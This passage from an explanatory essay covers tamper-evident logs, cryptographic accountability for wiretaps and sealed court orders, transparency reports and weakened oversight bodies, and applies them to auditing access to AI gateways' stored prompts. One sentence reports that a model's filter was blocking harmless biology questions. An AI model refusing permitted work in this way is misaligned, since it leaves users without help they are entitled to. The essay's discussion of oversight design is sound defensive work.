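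In a log of four entries, a customer who has entry 2 and the head needs two more fingerprints to check that the entry is in the log, the one for entry 1 and the joint one for entries 3 and 4. Each doubling of the log adds one more fingerprint. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the customer needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The customer can make this check without seeing anyone else's entries.

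A dishonest operator might keep two internally consistent logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the customer. Outside witnesses can prevent this. For example, the operator could send the log's head to five organisations every hour, and customers could accept only heads that at least three of them had signed. Two different heads for the same hour would need six signatures, so at least one of the five witnesses would have to sign both. The witnesses also check that each new head extends the previous log instead of replacing part of it. The operator can still rewrite the past hour's entries until the witnesses receive the next head.

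Public logs of this kind are already widely used. Browsers such as Chrome rely on them, through a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

### An encrypted record of wiretaps

A wiretap log is harder to open to outsiders, because the existence of a tap is secret. Bates, Butler and colleagues found in *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012) that the wiretap products whose manuals they could read kept few logs. This was partly deliberate, since a dishonest technician with a full log could expose every past and present tap. The researchers designed a log that its keeper cannot read.

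A device at the phone company, the encryptor, receives a copy of what the tapping system sends to the police. It encrypts and signs each record, then passes it to an outside organisation that stores the log. That organisation cannot tell what a record contains or which records belong to the same tap.

A court can check an individual tap for missing records by requesting all the records from a period, decrypting those that its key for that tap opens, and looking for gaps in their numbering. A dishonest keeper could still leave out the last few records without detection, because no later number would reveal the gap. The encryptor therefore adds dummy records, called heartbeats, at random times. If a tap's heartbeats come every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one in any half-hour is 1 − *e*⁻³, or about 95%, so a final half-hour with no records would be suspicious.

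An accountant can check the total number of taps without learning about any one of them. Each record contains encrypted counters, set to 1 if a tap is starting or ending and 0 otherwise. The keeper of the records can add the counters without decrypting them, and only the accountant can decrypt the sum. If 12 taps began in a month and the official files list 11, one was unauthorised. The accountant can then request totals for shorter and shorter periods and find the day it started in about five steps.

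To stop the keeper from leaving records out of the sum, each record also contains two hidden random numbers, its own and the previous record's. Suppose four records contain the pairs (4, 0), (9, 4), (2, 9) and (7, 2). The first numbers add up to 22 and the second numbers to 15. The difference is 7, which is the last record's own number because the others cancel out. If the keeper omits the second record, the difference becomes 2. The keeper cannot see the numbers, so it cannot correct the result.

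The log could also help the police. Bates and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a suspect with an internet phone can overload the recommended connection to the police by starting and abandoning more than six calls a second, causing some records to be lost. A court could compare the police's copy with the log to find what was missing.

The prototype handled about 30 records a second on one machine. Bates and colleagues estimated that three such machines could have logged all 20,899 US orders for call data in 2008. The estimate did not cover the 386 orders that year to record what people said.

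### Public proofs about sealed orders

Bates and colleagues' design lets courts and accountants check wiretaps but gives the public nothing to examine. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues tried to let anyone check how US investigators obtain data from technology companies. Judges often seal the court orders for this data and forget to unseal them. Companies are often forbidden to tell the user, who therefore cannot appeal. This secrecy can let abuse go on for a long time. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

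The system uses a public ledger that people can add to but not edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, which is a fingerprint of the order combined with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. The judge also posts the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data. With it they post a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved.
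3. The company checks the order and the police's commitment, hands over the data, and posts a commitment and a proof that the data matches the order.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to publish the order and the random number, and check them against the original commitment.

Police with a forged order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge's commitment would match it. If identifying a particular order would reveal too much, they can prove that their request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders. The slowest proofs took a couple of minutes to produce, and checking one took about a third of a second.

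Courts can also publish totals without showing one another their figures. Suppose one judge has issued 5 orders and another 2. The first splits 5 into 31, −40 and 14, the second splits 2 into 10, 6 and −14, and each sends one number to each of three appeals courts. The courts' sums are 41, −34 and 0, which add up to the correct total of 7, though no court has seen either judge's figure. The real design uses twelve appeals courts, which in a simulation added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds.

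| | Bates and colleagues | Frankle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it publishes | Nothing directly; an accountant receives totals | Commitments, expiry dates, proofs and totals |
| What it proves | Whether records of a tap are missing or altered, and how many taps began and ended | That a request matches a judge's order, and that the company's reply matches both |
| What it hides | Individual taps, from everyone except the court with the key | The target and the data, and optionally which order was used |
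| How the researchers tested it | Prototype with a day's call pattern from a university | Prototype with randomly generated data |

Neither paper reports a deployment, and neither system appears to have come into use since. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired the 2018 design, called it a "proof of concept", according to *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018).

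Both designs could be adapted to gateways. An employee who wants to open a stored prompt would take the place of the police, and whoever approves the request would take the place of the judge. But Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will follow the procedure, and Bates and colleagues assume that the auditors are honest. If a gateway's security manager approves their own searches, proof that each search was approved is little evidence that the searches were justified.

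### Courts, inspectors, regulators and users

No one can tell from a log alone, even a perfect one, whether an approval was justified. A person with the authority to ask questions has to judge that, and each possible overseer has a different weakness.

A judge can refuse a search before it happens but usually hears only from the side that wants it. An inspector inside an organisation can read its records and question its staff, as the NSA's inspector general did, but works for that organisation. An outside regulator is more independent and can order changes, as Italy's privacy regulator did at Telecom Italia. However, its authority normally ends at the national border, and a reseller's customers may live anywhere.

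The person whose messages were read is often the best judge of the stated reason, so notifying them is useful. An employee may know at once that there was no leak on the day someone searched their messages "for a leaked password". For wiretaps, US law normally requires the judge to have the people named in an order notified within 90 days of its end, though the judge can postpone the notice. Gateway operators can usually tell users much sooner. Notices also expose honest mistakes, as when Claude Fable 5's visible fallbacks let biologists see that a filter was catching harmless questions.

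Some notices have to wait, for example while a company investigates an employee for theft. A temporary delay can become permanent, as Frankle and colleagues describe with sealed court orders. A gateway could use their solution and record the notice's due date in a log that outsiders can see. If the date passes without a notice, an auditor can ask why, even without knowing who the employee is.

### What transparency reports can show

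Many technology companies publish counts of the government demands they receive. For 2016, Google reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement that affected 57,392 accounts, and Microsoft reported 9,907 requests that affected 24,288 users. Frankle and colleagues point out that these voluntary reports were among the few public figures on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish similar counts.

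Totals can reveal a sudden increase in requests, but they don't show how many were justified. More numbers may not settle an argument either. In 2026, supporters and critics of section 702 disagreed about what its published figures showed, according to CyberScoop's collected coverage, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*. Counts of government demands also leave out searches by a company's own staff, which would be the main concern with an employer's gateway.

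A gateway operator could report how many stored sessions people opened, why they opened them, who approved each access and how many users were notified. An auditor could then check a random sample of these accesses against the underlying records. If 1% of accesses were improper, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor should choose the sample only after the witnesses have received the log's head. Otherwise the operator could correct the selected entries before handing them over.

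If one search in 100,000 improperly targeted a journalist, a sample of 300 searches would almost certainly miss it. Auditors should therefore also examine every search of people in sensitive positions.

### Actions that nobody logs

Tamper-evident logs protect only the entries that are recorded in them. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events. In their system, a police force and a company that secretly cooperated could post nothing. They rely on a judge to notice the missing entries if the data ever becomes evidence in court. That would not help if the police wanted the data only for intelligence or blackmail.

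The design by Bates and colleagues also cannot detect a tap that bypasses its encryptor. They acknowledge that it would not have prevented an attack like the one in Athens, where the intruders changed the exchange's software. It depends on an honest phone company, and it would not help where the authorities require equipment that keeps no log, as the Russian ministry did in *Zakharov*.

Operators can reduce this problem by requiring a log entry before an action can proceed. If opening stored prompts takes three of five keyholders, each keyholder can refuse to help until the request is in the log and the witnesses have signed the log's head. Someone who steals the gateway operator's password then cannot open a prompt without leaving a record. An attested enclave can do something similar for live traffic, since attestation shows that its program writes an entry before releasing anything.

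An ordinary gateway has no equivalent protection for live traffic, because an administrator can copy requests from memory without using any function that writes to the log. Comparing the gateway's log with the provider's records helps in some cases. If the provider recorded 10,400 requests through the gateway's account and the log lists 10,000, the other 400 need an explanation. But the comparison would not reveal someone who only copied passing requests, because copying changes neither number.

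### A log worth stealing

A detailed log of searches is also a list of the people an operator or government is interested in. The hackers who reportedly reached Google's surveillance database in 2010 wanted this kind of information.

The visible part of the log should therefore contain only commitments, with the details encrypted and stored elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the operator can delete a record but leave its fingerprint in the log so that later fingerprints still match. An auditor can then confirm that the entry existed but not what it contained, so the operator should not delete any records until the audit of that period is complete.

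Even when a log's entries are unreadable, their timing can reveal information. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a criminal group in a low-crime area, which might change its behaviour on learning only that a local judge had approved some surveillance. They suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. In Bates and colleagues' system, heartbeats help hide the timing of real records because the log's keeper cannot tell the two apart. A small company could post its entries in a daily batch of fixed size, padded with dummy entries, so that an employee under investigation would not see a sudden new entry.

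Someone still has to hold the keys to the detailed records. In Bates and colleagues' design, the court auditor receives a separate key for each tap, so stealing one key would expose only one tap. The accountant's key reveals only counts.

### Overseers who are removed or never told

An overseer can weaken quickly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews the work of US intelligence agencies, needs three of its five seats filled for a quorum. In early 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving the board with one member, Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum.

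Two of the three sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that they won in May 2025, when a judge found that the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body was incompatible with removal at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended the judgment during the government's appeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025), it then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of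 Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence.

The board is still working. Its staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April, shortly before the power was due to expire, and the report lists Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the staff largely praised the power's value and that civil liberties groups questioned the findings. Williams said in 2025 that, before the removals, the full board had adopted a policy allowing the staff's work to be published as long as one member remains.

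The staff's conclusions may be right, but a board with one member cannot give readers opposing arguments to compare, as the full board did in 2023 when its members disagreed in their report on section 702 and published separate views. Anyone serving on the board also now knows that the president can remove a critic.

Inspectors are vulnerable too. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* notes that the administration also dismissed inspectors general across federal agencies.

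An overseer can also do its job without the public learning what it found. A US senator said the intelligence court's March 2026 ruling on section 702 "found major compliance problems". The government had 180 days to declassify and release the ruling. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deadline passed on 13 September and that EPIC requested the ruling in October. The intelligence director's office promised to handle the request quickly but ignored two follow-up emails, and EPIC sued on 24 November.

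The court itself depends on what the agencies tell it. Frankle and colleagues report that it has voiced concern about having no independent way to check whether the agencies obey its orders. They suggest that the agencies could give the court proofs of compliance like those in the paper's design. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a related way to hold officials to account when even the law they follow is secret.

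EPIC could at least tell that the deadline had been missed, because it knew that a ruling existed and when it was due. Gateway operators can set similar deadlines by promising a signed audit every three months, so that customers will notice if one is missing. Customers can also choose auditors whom the operator cannot dismiss on its own.

Under a stricter arrangement, the keyholders would refuse to open stored prompts for the operator whenever the latest audit is more than 30 days late. An operator that dismissed its auditor would then lose access to the records, which gives it a reason to appoint another. Because a late audit could also block an urgent investigation, the keyholders would need an emergency exception and would have to log every use of it.
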